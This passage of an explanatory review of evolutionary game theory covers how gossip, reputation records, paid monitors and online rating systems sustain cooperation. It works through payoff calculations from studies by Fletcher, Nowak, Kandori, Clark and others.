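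Wu and colleagues found few experiments relevant to their predictions, but the results were consistent with them. In one, by Peters and Fonseca, people were more likely to mislead outsiders than members of their own group when the truth would have helped the listener.

### Checking what people say

Listeners can also compare reports. If one speaker in five lies, a listener who believes a single speaker is wrong 20% of the time. Following the majority of three speakers reduces this to about 10%, and following the majority of five reduces it to about 6%. This works only if the speakers lie independently. Three friends of a defector may all tell the same lie, and three honest people may be repeating one liar. Checking also raises a problem that Számadó and colleagues call "second order honesty". If Charlie catches Alice lying, he still has to convince everybody else that he is telling the truth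 about her.

*Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* (Samu and Takács, 2021) tested cross-checking with 234 students in Budapest. In each round, students played two prisoner's dilemmas. Both players earned 1,500 forints if they both cooperated and 500 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 2,000 and the other earned nothing. From the sixth round on, they could send each other a happy, neutral or sad face about a third player, and they gave everyone a private trust score from 0 to 100.

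The researchers gave students a motive to lie by basing each student's pay on how their average score compared with those of five rivals. Each point of difference was worth 2 forints in some sessions and 20 in others. In a third of the sessions, students could ask for a second opinion about the same person. In another third, they could send gossip back to whoever had just gossiped to them, which was meant to imitate social bonding.

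Students spoke worse of their rivals. Cross-checking stopped this when little money was at stake, but not when competition was strong. It also did not increase cooperation, which averaged 31% with cross-checking, 40% with returned gossip and 42% with neither. Each combination of conditions had only two sessions, so these differences may partly reflect which students happened to play together. Samu and Takács note that students who could cross-check often received contradictory reports and became more reluctant to praise people with good reputations.

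Lies alone don't explain the low cooperation. In every condition, students who had cooperated more in the past were more likely to receive cooperation, so reputations remained informative. Students also discounted criticism from people they distrusted, which gives gossips some reason to protect their credibility.

The harm done by false gossip depends on the kind of lie. Fonseca and Peters (2017) studied inaccurate gossip in trust games, where one player hands money to another who may return some of it. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* reports that cooperation fell when the experimenters distorted the messages, but not when the players themselves chose to lie. Most of those players were exaggerating to punish defectors or help the listener. An exaggerated complaint about a defector still warns the listener about the right person, unlike a false complaint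 about a cooperator. In the later experiment by Peters and Fonseca, players lied twice as often when competing, though Giardini and colleagues report that the lies had no discernible effect on trust.

### Gossip, punishment and motives

Gossip may still be better than the alternatives. *Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016) compared gossip with fines among 265 Americans who played online in groups of four. In each of four rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally. Some players could send notes about group members to those members' next groups, and some could give up one point to take three from another player. Others could do both, and the rest could do neither.

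Players contributed 7.4 points per round when gossip was possible and 6.4 when it wasn't, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The option to punish had no significant overall effect on contributions, but it reduced earnings, as the following averages show. These are calculated from the means and differences that the researchers report.

| Total points earned | No punishment | Punishment |
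|---|---|---|
| No gossip | 63.3 | 48.5 |
| Gossip | 66.7 | 61.8 |

Gossip raised earnings by about 3 points when players could not punish each other, and by about 13 when they could. Players punished less if they could gossip, so much of gossip's advantage came from replacing punishment, which was more destructive. In a later trust game without gossip or punishment, players who had been able to gossip trusted their partners with more points (7.9 out of 10, compared with 6.4) and returned a larger share.

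The comparison favours gossip because notes were free while fines cost money, and because players had no obvious reason to lie. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* simulated what happens when gossips have less honourable motives. Agents played in pairs and then told their current partner about their previous one. "Pro-social" gossips told the truth, "pro-self" gossips always said that the previous partner had defected, and "emotion-venting" gossips reported only real defections. Agents believed everything they heard about another agent and became more or less cooperative towards it accordingly.

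When agents were paired at random, pro-self and emotion-venting gossip both reduced cooperation compared with relying on personal experience. Emotion-venting gossips never lied, but they did harm by leaving out good news. Truthful gossip increased cooperation only if most agents were inclined to cooperate from the start. In less cooperative groups, it just spread bad news faster. These differences almost disappeared when agents could choose their partners, and cooperation rose from 15–25% to 85–90% whatever the gossips' motives.

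The simulation's agents never protect themselves by questioning a report or distrusting a source. Their motives are also fixed, so the simulation can't show whether truthful gossips would survive competition with the others.

### Why people gossip at all

Pan, Hsiao and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the evolution of gossip*, argue that gossips benefit because others treat them better. CDDRL's *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation* (2026), a summary from a Stanford research centre, describes their simulation. Agents play a game in which a cooperator loses 1 and the partner gains 3. Each agent either gossips or doesn't, and follows one of six rules for when to cooperate. "Opportunists" cooperate with gossips, who might tell others about a defection, and defect against everyone else. "Exploiters" cooperate only with partners they think they can't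 easily take advantage of.

On average, 90% of the agents ended up as gossips and 78% cooperated. Exploiters made up 57% of the population and opportunists 18%. Gossips and opportunists depend on each other. Opportunists cooperate with gossips to protect their own reputations, which gives gossips an advantage over non-gossips. With 18% opportunists, a known gossip receives about 0.18 × 3 = 0.54 more per interaction than a non-gossip, if other agents treat the two alike. Gossiping can then bring a net benefit as long as it costs less than that.

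When Pan and colleagues removed this effect, so that gossip spread reputations but didn't change how people treated gossips, gossiping failed to spread. This agrees with Suzuki and Kimura's free-rider argument. In Suzuki and Kimura's model, nobody gained by watching the reporters, but opportunists have a selfish reason to watch them, which is to learn when they can safely defect. The free-rider problem therefore doesn't simply shift from reporting to watching the reporters.

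This answers the free-rider argument for people who report how others treated them, but less well for bystanders. An opportunist helps Alice because she would complain if he didn't. But she gets the same protection if she never reports how he treats Bob, and she saves the effort of watching them. A theory in which third parties judge each refusal depends on these bystander reports.

To be protected, Alice must also be known as a gossip, and people who merely seem talkative would get the same protection without gossiping. In everyday life, however, gossips have reason to be discreet. The Dutch participants tended to share information about others' cooperativeness in ways that limited the risk of retaliation.

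The explanation also assumes that gossip is honest. Dana Nau, one of Pan's co-authors, said in Maryland Today's *Can't Stand Gossip?* that gossip is useful "assuming the information is honest". The threat of gossip gives Alice some reason to be accurate about her own partners, because nobody would gain by treating her well if she called everyone bad. But she has no such reason to be accurate about people she never deals with.

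The Budapest experiment offers some evidence that people reward gossips directly. Students gave slightly higher trust scores to those who sent them gossip, and scores about four points lower to those who could have sent some but didn't. They may have valued the information itself, whereas Pan's opportunists cooperate to avoid exposure.

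## Whether indirect reciprocity is a form of assortment

When reputation, gossip or monitoring fees sustain cooperation, they do so by directing help towards some people and away from others. Some biologists call this assortment and argue that every explanation of altruism reduces to it. They see indirect reciprocity as one of many ways to produce assortment, while others consider it a separate mechanism. They disagree partly because "assortment" has two meanings.

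### Two meanings of assortment

"Assortment" can mean that cooperators meet other cooperators more often than they would by chance, as when relatives live close together. We can call this assorted meetings. It can also mean that help goes disproportionately to those who give it, regardless of who meets whom. We can call this assorted help.

In indirect reciprocity with random meetings, help is assorted even though meetings are not. If a quarter of the population are discriminators, then discriminators and defectors alike meet a discriminator in a quarter of their encounters. But discriminators help one another and refuse the defectors they recognise.

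Fletcher and Zwick (2006), in *Unifying the Theories of Inclusive Fitness and Reciprocal Altruism*, connect the two meanings to two versions of Hamilton's rule, rb > c. Hamilton first used r for genetic relatedness, but later let it measure how much carriers of a helping gene tend to interact with other carriers, for whatever reason:

r = Cov(G_A, G_O) / Var(G_A)

G_A is 1 for an individual who carries the gene and 0 for one who doesn't, and G_O is the average value among those the individual interacts with. The covariance is positive if carriers tend to meet carriers, so this r measures assorted meetings. In 1985 David Queller replaced the partners' genes with behaviour:

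r = Cov(G_A, P_O) / Cov(G_A, P_A)

P_A is how much the individual helps, and P_O is how much the individual's partners help. This r measures assorted help.

Fletcher and Zwick compared the two versions in populations of tit for tat players and defectors who pair up at random. Random pairing makes the gene-based r zero, so that version implies that tit for tat can't spread. Queller's version correctly predicts when it does. With b = 4, c = 1 and ten rounds per pair, tit for tat spreads once more than 1 in 27 players use it.

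### Calculating r for discriminators

In a population with only two strategies, Queller's r is the extra help that users of one strategy receive, divided by the extra help they give. Suppose a share z of the population are discriminators in good standing, the rest are defectors, and a donor knows any given reputation with probability q.

1. A discriminator helps all discriminators, and also the defectors whose reputation is unknown. The chance of giving help is z + (1 − z)(1 − q), or 1 − q(1 − z). Defectors give none, so this is the extra help given.
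2. A discriminator receives help whenever the donor is a discriminator, which has a chance of z. A defector receives help only from discriminators who don't know the defector's reputation, which has a chance of z(1 − q). The extra help received is the difference, zq.
3. Therefore r = zq / [1 − q(1 − z)].
4. Each extra act of help received is worth b and each extra act given costs c, so discriminators do better than defectors if rb exceeds c.

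The table gives the results for q = 0.8, b = 2 and c = 1, for one turn as donor and one as recipient.

| Share of discriminators, z | Discriminator gives | Discriminator receives | Defector receives | r | Discriminator's payoff minus defector's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.17 | −0.16 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.29 | −0.12 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
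| 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| almost 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Discriminators do better than defectors once they exceed a quarter of the population, because r is then greater than c/b = 0.5. When discriminators are rare, most of the help they give goes to defectors they don't recognise. As they become common, r approaches q, which is why the condition q > c/b looks like Hamilton's rule.

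### The argument for assortment

Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, make the general case with a public goods game. Players form groups of N, and each cooperator pays c to add b to a fund that the whole group shares equally. Fletcher and Doebeli divide each player's payoff into what comes from the player's own act and what comes from other people's acts. Let e_C be the average number of cooperators among a cooperator's groupmates, and e_D the average number among a defector's. Cooperators spread if

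e_C × b/N + (b/N − c) > e_D × b/N.

A cooperator gets back b/N from their own contribution. If that is less than the contribution's cost, c, cooperators can spread only if they receive more from others (e_C) than defectors do (e_D). In the donation game, donors get nothing back from their own act, so to spread they always need more help from others than defectors get.

Fletcher and Zwick list reputation among the ways to produce such a difference. Applied to indirect reciprocity, the argument runs:

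1. A trait spreads only if its carriers earn more on average than other people.
2. Helping costs c and brings the helper nothing directly. People with a helping trait can therefore earn more only if others help them more, by enough to cover the cost.
3. Under indirect reciprocity, reputation brings about this difference, because discriminators refuse people they know to be defectors.
4. An association between having a trait and receiving help is assortment, so indirect reciprocity works by assortment.

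This argument does not require donor and recipient to share genes. Fletcher and Doebeli imagine bacteria in which either of two genes, A or B, makes the carrier give up some fitness to produce a useful enzyme. An experimenter always pairs A carriers with B carriers, and non-producers with each other. Carriers never help a partner with the same gene, but both genes spread and the non-producers die out.

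Fletcher and Zwick make the same point with a model of two species that help each other. In one simulation, members of one species gave up 2 to provide a benefit of only 1.5. Cooperation still took over in both species because members of the other species provided a benefit of 5 in return. So the b in Hamilton's rule has to be the benefit that helpers receive, which can differ from the benefit they give.

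### Mechanism or bookkeeping?

*Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) extends Nowak's earlier article and treats indirect reciprocity as one of five mechanisms, along with direct reciprocity, kin selection, group selection and network reciprocity, in which cooperators survive by forming clusters. Taylor and Nowak agree that all five produce assortment, but call assortment "the consequence of a mechanism". For indirect reciprocity, the mechanism is that people monitor each other's dealings.

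They also point out that calling all five mechanisms "assortment" can hide differences between them. Direct and indirect reciprocity need conditional strategies, while the other three mechanisms can support people who help unconditionally. Under both kinds of reciprocity, a population of defectors is always stable. Among full siblings, by contrast, r is one half however rare helpers are, so if b is three times c, even the first helper does well. With the same benefit and q = 0.8, discriminators do well only if they make up more than 12.5% of the population.

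Fletcher and Doebeli could reply that their method doesn't hide this difference, since e_C and e_D depend on who is in the population. In the table above, r falls towards zero as discriminators become rare, which is why defectors are stable.

A more serious objection is that saying helpers received enough extra help only restates that they had higher payoffs. The argument's first premise is true of any trait that natural selection favours, and its second follows by subtracting the cost of helping. To calculate r, we had to know how often people know reputations and whom discriminators refuse to help, and with that information we could have compared the payoffs directly.

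Fletcher and Doebeli concede much of this. They describe their approach as one accounting method among several and say that the real problem is to identify what produces assortment. They defend the method because it shows that altruism can be understood without kin selection or group selection. The title of a 2010 reply to critics, listed on Fletcher's *Research* page, calls assortment "a more fundamental explanation" than inclusive fitness or multilevel selection.

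Queller (2011), in *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind*, distinguishes inclusive fitness, an accounting method, from kin selection, a process that other methods can also describe. By the same reasoning, r is part of an account of indirect reciprocity, and the process itself is observing, judging and refusing. Taylor and Nowak also call how assortment comes about the crucial question, so the two sides agree about what needs explaining.

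Another calculation by Fletcher and Zwick shows how much r depends on how interactions are counted. They treat all ten rounds between two players as a single interaction. Pairing is random and each strategy counts as one fixed behaviour, so r is zero. The success of tit for tat appears instead as synergy, a bonus of 27 when two tit for tat players meet.

We can do the same for reputation. Let q = 0.8, b = 2 and c = 1, and treat each meeting as a single event in which both players take one turn as donor. A discriminator then loses 0.2 to give the other player 0.4, and two discriminators who meet each get a bonus of 0.8. Discriminators do better if 0.8z is greater than 0.2, which again gives a threshold of z = 0.25. The threshold is the same in both accounts, but one explains it by assortment and the other by synergy. We would expect this if assortment were a bookkeeping quantity rather than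 a cause.

Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, find only four ways of relaxing the dilemma among the five mechanisms, because direct and indirect reciprocity share a payoff matrix. Taylor and Nowak can still separate the two by whether people rely on their own experience or on that of others, but the matrix doesn't show this difference in process.

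Other researchers use "assortment" more narrowly. *Pathways to social evolution* (2012) separates the assortment of genotypes from behavioural responsiveness, which includes reciprocity. Cooney (2019), in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation*, also lists assortative interactions and reciprocity separately. In this narrower sense, indirect reciprocity with random meetings is not assortment. Biologists also disagree about Hamilton's rule, which underlies the argument. According to *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, some consider it completely general and others think it almost always wrong.

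Indirect reciprocity needs assortment, because discriminators can earn more than defectors only if they receive help more often. But comparing discriminators only with defectors treats helping and discriminating as a single trait, and people can do one without the other.

### Which trait has to be assorted

When people form their opinions independently, helping is rewarded but discriminating is not. The slope P_b in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* is the extra help a person receives for each extra act of help they give, which is the same quantity as r. Under simple standing with 2% assessment errors, P_b is 0.84, and this value favours unconditional cooperators over discriminators when b = 5 and c = 1.

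People who help at random do exactly as well as discriminators if they help equally often. There is therefore strong assortment between giving and receiving help, but none between discriminating and receiving help. Hamilton's rule correctly predicts that helping will spread in this case, but members of a population protect it from defectors by refusing to help them.

A donor gains from discriminating only if helping different people brings different returns. We can calculate one r for helping someone the donor thinks good and another for helping someone the donor thinks bad. For discriminating to be the best policy, c/b must lie below the first value and above the second. The table applies the formulas for opinion agreement, h_G, with 2% assessment errors.

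| Opinions | Simple standing: r for helping the good | Simple standing: r for helping the bad | Stern judging: r for helping the good | Stern judging: r for helping the bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| h_G = 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.92 | −0.32 |
| Public assessment | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 |

When people form their opinions independently, helping someone the donor thinks good changes the help the donor later receives by the same amount as helping someone the donor thinks bad. This holds under each norm, so no benefit-to-cost ratio makes discriminating strictly better. The two effects differ when people's opinions agree. Under stern judging, donors who help people they think bad then receive less help afterwards. Indirect reciprocity is therefore stable only if some acts of help go unrewarded.

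Paying for monitoring is another trait that needs its own assortment. When the group is very large, a payment resembles a contribution to Fletcher and Doebeli's public fund, because the payer's own share of the benefit is negligible. In the model by Sasaki and colleagues, payers receive no more help than discriminators who evade the fee, unless non-payers are labelled ineligible for help. Help is then assorted with paying as well as with helping. But the label introduces another trait, refusing to help evaders, which goes unrewarded when everyone pays and nobody makes mistakes.

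Which trait must be assorted depends on which traits can vary separately. If people can only discriminate and bear the costs or defect and bear none, we need only compare those two strategies. If they can drop one part of the strategy and keep the rest, each costly part must bring its own benefit. The assortment argument gives the right answer for any trait we apply it to, but it doesn't specify which traits to check.

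### Choosing partners by reputation

Reputation can also affect who meets whom. If people seek out partners known to be good, meetings become assorted as well as help.

We can extend the worked example to include both. Suppose that in a fraction m of their meetings, discriminators choose a partner for its good reputation, and this partner is always another discriminator. Their other meetings are random, and in these they still refuse to help defectors they recognise.

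1. A discriminator meets another discriminator with probability m + (1 − m)z. A defector meets a discriminator with probability (1 − m)z. The difference, m, measures how assorted the meetings are.
2. The extra help that discriminators receive is m + (1 − m)zq.
3. The extra help they give is m + (1 − m)[1 − q(1 − z)].
4. Dividing the extra help received by the extra help given gives r.

If m is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula. If discriminators helped everyone they met at random, r would equal m, and only the assorted meetings would favour them. The next table shows how the two combine for q = 0.8 and b/c = 2.

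| Meetings with a chosen partner, m | Share of discriminators needed to spread |
|---|---|
| 0% | above 25% |
| 5% | above 18% |
| 10% | above 11% |
| 15% | above 3% |
| more than 17% | any share |

Above the last threshold, defection is no longer stable. With random meetings, it stays stable unless everyone's reputation is known. This result assumes that discriminators can find each other even when they are very rare. A lone discriminator has no other discriminator to choose, but a few who can recognise each other could be enough to start cooperation.

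Partner choice also spares donors from having to refuse defectors, which is probably part of why Roberts found almost complete cooperation under image scoring.

The two sides classify partner choice differently. Fletcher and Doebeli treat it as another conditional behaviour that creates assortment, citing a 2008 model by McNamara and colleagues in which individuals leave partners who don't cooperate enough. Taylor and Nowak describe a similar process, "active linking", in which people on a network make and break connections. They say it can be viewed as direct reciprocity, because cooperators have longer-lasting interactions than defectors. But they classify punishment as indirect reciprocity if the target defected against someone else. By that standard, avoiding a stranger because of what others report is also indirect reciprocity.

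Being selective about partners is itself a trait, and it spreads only if it benefits those who have it. *The Evolution of Assortment with Multiple Simultaneous Games* (2015) describes a model in which selection favours more assortment only if members of the population differ in how cooperative they are. In the worked example, a discriminator gains (1 − z)(b − qc) by replacing a random meeting with a chosen one. For b = 2, c = 1 and q = 0.8, the gain is 0.6 when half the population are defectors, 0.12 when a tenth are, and zero when none are, because there is then no one to avoid.

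People who choose partners by reputation therefore gain less from the effort as others behave better, just like donors who incur a cost to check recipients. If finding a good partner has a cost of 0.1, it is no longer worthwhile once defectors fall below about 8% of the population. Sasaki and colleagues note that studies of structured populations suggest cooperators assort by reputation, but that little is known about how the cost of information affects this on a network.

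## Public records and rating systems

Choosing good partners and refusing bad ones both require information about strangers. A public record can give everyone the same information, which prevents the disagreements about reputations that cause norms such as stern judging to fail. But a fuller record takes more work to keep, so it is useful to know the least information strangers need about each other.

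Economists usually study this with a prisoner's dilemma in which both players choose at the same time. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 1 + g and the other loses l. A player therefore gains g by defecting against a cooperator and saves l by defecting against a defector. If each player is a donor to the other in the donation game, g and l are equal, because refusing saves c whatever the partner does. With payoffs scaled so that mutual cooperation earns 1, both equal c/(b − c), or 0.25 for b = 5 and c = 1.

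### When strangers see nothing

Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that cooperation is possible even when people know only what has happened to them personally. Everyone cooperates until they take part in an interaction where someone defects, and from then on they defect against everybody. One defection therefore spreads through the group. With random pairs in a group of 100, one defector becomes about 8 after three rounds, 49 after six and nearly 100 after nine. A patient player won't defect first, because others will eventually defect against them in turn.

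But people who meet a defector also need a reason to defect against later partners. While defection is still rare, they may do better by continuing to cooperate, which slows its spread. Kandori's solution requires l to be large compared with g and the size of the group. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, calls the required l implausibly large for big groups and adds that a single defection destroys cooperation altogether.

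Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, made the punishment milder. After each round, a public random signal sometimes triggers an amnesty, and all players go back to cooperating. Ellison set the chance of an amnesty so that nobody gains by defecting first. Once others are defecting, one more defector makes less difference, so anyone who has met a defector prefers to defect too. The scheme works for any g and l if players are patient enough, and it still works with a low rate of independent mistakes.

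Contagious punishment is much less secure against people who always defect, since they start a new outbreak of defection after every amnesty. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proved that cooperation is impossible among anonymous, randomly matched players if some of them may always take the same action and the number of such players is uncertain in a suitably smooth way. According to *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017), participants in experiments don't behave as the theory of contagious punishment predicts.

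### Records of a person's own actions

Now suppose that strangers can look up what a person did in the past, but not whom that person was dealing with. This is the first-order information that image scoring uses. Whether it can support discrimination depends on g and l:

1. Alice's record depends only on her own actions, so cooperating improves her future by the same amount whoever her partner is.
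2. She has a reason to cooperate with a good partner, who will cooperate, only if this improvement is worth more than g.
3. She has a reason to defect against a bad partner, who will defect, only if it is worth less than l.
4. Both can be true only if g is less than l.

In the donation game, g equals l, so Alice can at best be indifferent. Brandt and Sigmund found the same weakness in image scoring, where discriminators never earn more than both of the other strategies.

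In principle, players can sustain cooperation even if they are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, constructed a form of cooperation in which every player is always indifferent. This form exists for any g and l, whereas giving players a strict reason to follow the rules requires g to be less than l (Celiktemur, 2011, *Micro Theory Reading Group*). In the donation game, generous scoring makes players indifferent in a similar way.

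Players who are indifferent between helping and refusing, whatever the record contains, gain nothing by reading it. For this reason, Takahashi's result fails if looking up a partner's past has any cost, as Awaya (2014) showed in *Community enforcement with observation costs*. Awaya restored cooperation by letting players talk to each other.

Heller and Mohlin tested whether cooperation survives when a small share of people follow fixed strategies. If g is greater than l, everyone else ends up defecting, however many past actions they can see. If g is less than l, cooperation is stable when players see at least two randomly chosen past actions. They cooperate if they see no defections, sometimes defect if they see one, and always defect if they see two or more. In the donation game, g equals l, which Heller and Mohlin set aside as a "knife-edge" exception.

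A record can also simply count defections. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020), players have a good record until their count reaches a threshold, after which it stays bad for life. Two players with good records cooperate, and otherwise both defect. The threshold has to be high enough that mistakes don't soon give everyone a bad record, but low enough that players with good records can't defect freely.

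There is also a limit on how many players can have good records. Suppose a player one defection away from a bad record meets a bad partner. The player is supposed to defect, but could cooperate at a loss of l to keep the good record. If a share m of players have good records, the player would then expect to meet m/(1 − m) good partners before the next bad one, earning 1 from each. For defecting to be the better choice, l must be greater than m/(1 − m), so m can't exceed l/(1 + l). With l = 2.5, at most 71% of players can have good records.

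Clark and colleagues found that, when lives are long and mistakes are rare, such strategies sustain cooperation only if g is less than l/(1 + l). In the donation game, this would require c/(b − c) to be less than c/b, which is never true. The condition is easier to meet when cooperators protect each other. For example, mobbing a predator is dangerous for each animal but much more dangerous for one that does it alone.

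### Adding what the partner did

Records can work better if they include information about the other player. Heller and Mohlin compared four kinds of record. The last column of the table shows their conditions applied to the donation game.

| What strangers see of a person's past interactions | Cooperation is stable if | In the donation game |
|---|---|---|
| What the person did | g < l | players are at best indifferent |
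| Whether both players cooperated | g < (l + 1)/2 | b > 2c |
| What both players did | g < (l + 1)/2 | b > 2c |
| What the person did when the partner cooperated | always | b > c |

The second row describes disputes in which outsiders can't tell who was at fault. Each defection then leaves a mark on two records, the defector's and the victim's. If b is less than 2c, people will cooperate only if a mark leads to defection at least half the time. But then the two marks from each defection produce at least one new defection on average, so defections never die out.

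Records like those in the last row leave out how people treat defectors, which observers also ignore under Staying. Nobody has to know the partner's history, because the partner's action in the same interaction determines whether a defection counts. This doesn't work when only one player acts, as in the usual donation game. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, likewise found that records reflecting both players' actions can support far more actions in equilibrium than records of one player's actions.

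Errors are especially damaging to cooperation when records don't identify who was at fault. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, studied interactions that always fail if anyone defects and sometimes fail even if both players cooperate. Strangers see only each other's successes and failures. By their formula, with b = 5 and c = 1, players can cooperate in at most 96% of interactions when 5% of attempts at mutual cooperation fail, 82% when 20% fail, and none when more than 36% fail. No cooperation is possible if b is less than 2c. More frequent errors reduce cooperation more in a community than between two people who always deal with each other, because defection also spreads to people who had no part in the original failure.

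In *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021) found experimentally that information about partners' past play may not increase cooperation by itself. They estimated that some participants always defected.

### Monitors who compete for customers

Records that reflect standing require someone to judge each act, and the free-rider argument explains why volunteers may not do it. Nakamura and Dieckmann modelled two professional monitors who sell reputations to discriminators. Each monitor chooses two things:

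- A fee for each reputation that a customer looks up.
- An observation rate, which is the share of interactions the monitor watches. Watching none costs nothing, and the cost rises without limit as the rate approaches 100%.

When a monitor hasn't watched an interaction, it makes up an entry at no cost. Made-up entries match the population average, so if 90% of players are good, 90% of made-up entries are "good". A monitor that watches half of all interactions would then give a good reputation to 45% of the players who refuse to help a good recipient, even if it never misjudges what it sees.

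Competition limits this fraud. Occasionally, one monitor slightly changes its fee or observation rate. Customers compare how much each monitor's customers earn and vote for the monitor they prefer, and the less popular monitor copies its rival before losing customers. In the main simulations, a monitor whose customers earned 0.1 more than the other's would receive 73% of the votes. Customers don't need to check whether an entry is true, because bad information lowers their earnings.

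The results depend on how monitors judge. Under image scoring, cooperation collapsed even when everyone started as a discriminator. Monitors watched more at first, but they gave bad reputations to customers who refused to help defectors. Better monitoring therefore led to less help, so demand for monitoring disappeared and defectors took over.

Under simple standing (which Nakamura and Dieckmann call "mild") and stern judging, monitoring could develop even if monitors watched nothing at first. With b = 10 and c = 1, it failed to develop when 30% of players were discriminators and the rest defectors, but did develop when half were discriminators. Customers also had to react strongly to differences between monitors, and faster than players changed their own strategies. Otherwise players stopped discriminating before the monitors had improved.

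Stern monitoring was easier to establish than mild monitoring, and it also won when the two competed with equal fees and observation rates. Customers of the stern monitor earn more because customers of the mild monitor help them more often than they help in return. But when there were many defectors, image-scoring monitors could displace stern ones, and mild monitors could then displace the image-scoring ones.

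The winning monitor is not the one most useful to the population. Disagreements between two stern monitors spread as they do between private observers, so customers need very accurate information. Stern monitors kept watching almost everything even when observing was expensive. Mild monitors watched less as the cost rose, yet their customers cooperated more.

Nakamura and Dieckmann acknowledge that real monitors might lie for bribes instead of faking entries at random. They also assume that customers only announce their preferences. If customers switched monitors, one monitor might take the whole market, which would end the disagreements but also the competition that keeps monitors honest.

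### One institution with several judges

A single public institution avoids conflicting records, but its mistakes affect everyone. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* describes an institution whose members judge people separately and then announce a joint verdict. A strict institution calls someone good only if all its members do, while a tolerant one needs only one favourable opinion.

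Suppose a rating institution has two members who follow image scoring and each independently misjudge 2% of acts. If the institution is tolerant, it wrongly gives a helper a bad rating only 0.04% of the time, but it gives a good rating to someone who refused to help about 4% of the time. If it is strict, it gives a helper a bad rating about 4% of the time and someone who refused a good rating only 0.04% of the time.

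Whether a tolerant or a strict institution works better depends on the norm. In simulations of 50 players with b = 5, c = 1 and 2% errors, tolerant institutions worked best under image scoring and shunning, where one bad reputation can lead to many others. Strict ones worked best under simple standing and stern judging. With the right degree of strictness, an institution could support high cooperation under all four norms, and two members were usually enough. This improves on a single judge by adding only one member, and it resembles the private rule of looking twice and forgiving once.

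People in the model could also choose between the institution's verdicts and their own opinions. Following the institution's verdicts could spread by imitation, because sharing them reduces disagreement and raises payoffs. In the model, however, the institution already existed and its members judged honestly.

### How online ratings compare

Ratings on sites such as eBay and Airbnb are mostly records of a person's own conduct. Clark and colleagues point out that users normally rate a partner without knowing anything about the partner's earlier partners. In the donation game, such records give donors no strict reason to discriminate, and a donor who helps a defector may gain a better reputation. Buyers do have a strict reason, because a buyer who trusts a dishonest seller loses money. Avoiding a bad seller also does not harm the buyer's record. Fudenberg and Wolitzky cite a model by Bhaskar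 and Thomas in which only one side can cheat. Defection then cannot spread, and a community can do as well as a fixed partnership.

Sellers seem to lose by cheating. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, report two studies from 2000 which suggest that negative comments lower the prices sellers receive on eBay, at least for some kinds of product. Neither study showed a clear effect of positive comments. One buyer told them of a seller who, after a mix-up, sent back more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment.

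A seller's record can look better than the seller's conduct. Nakamura and Dieckmann note that customers often leave no feedback because it takes extra work, and fear of retaliation can make unhappy customers the least likely to leave any. In 1998, eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, urged users to post negative comments when sellers deserved them. Friedman and Resnick thought users were holding back because they expected negative comments in return. Suppose one sale in ten goes badly, and 60% of satisfied buyers leave a comment but only 20% of dissatisfied ones do. Then fewer than 4% of comments are negative. Buyers can still compare sellers if everyone's ratings are inflated to the same degree, but a seller who retaliates more than others will look better by comparison.

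Most of this evidence is anecdotal and comes from the early years of online trade, so it doesn't tell us how common these distortions are now. Theory suggests that deleted and invented reviews could do more damage than missing ones. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studied people who can erase entries from their own records:

1. After any refusal, a player can erase it and return to the record they had before. Their prospects therefore never get worse.
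2. So the only reason to help is that a new good entry improves their prospects by at least the cost of helping.
3. Prospects can't improve forever, because there is a limit to how much help anyone can receive. The number of times a player is willing to help is therefore limited too.

Suppose that b = 5, c = 1, and a player values each round's payoff at 95% of the previous round's. The player's future payoffs are then worth at most 100. Each act of help must raise that value by at least 1/0.95, so the player helps at most 95 times on average. That is less than a tenth of the rounds in a life of 1,000 rounds, and a negligible share of a longer life.

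Adding false entries has a similar effect if the record is noisy. When people can improve their records at any time, their prospects never get better, so only the threat of losing those prospects can motivate them to help. Noise erodes the prospects of even honest people. If genuine entries are perfectly accurate, cooperation can survive invented praise, because a player who has never defected has no bad entry and one who has can't remove it. A platform that can't stop both kinds of manipulation should therefore prioritize preventing deletions.

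### Cheap new identities

Users can erase their entire record by creating a new account. The models in earlier sections usually give newcomers a good reputation, so a defector who changes names after every refusal to help would always receive help. When b = 5 and c = 1, this defector would earn 5 for every 4 that an honest player earns.

Friedman and Resnick's game is equivalent to the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, played in both directions. Their solution is to require "dues" from newcomers, who help established players without being helped in return. After one round, the newcomers are established too. Cheats gain nothing by changing names, since they would owe dues again.

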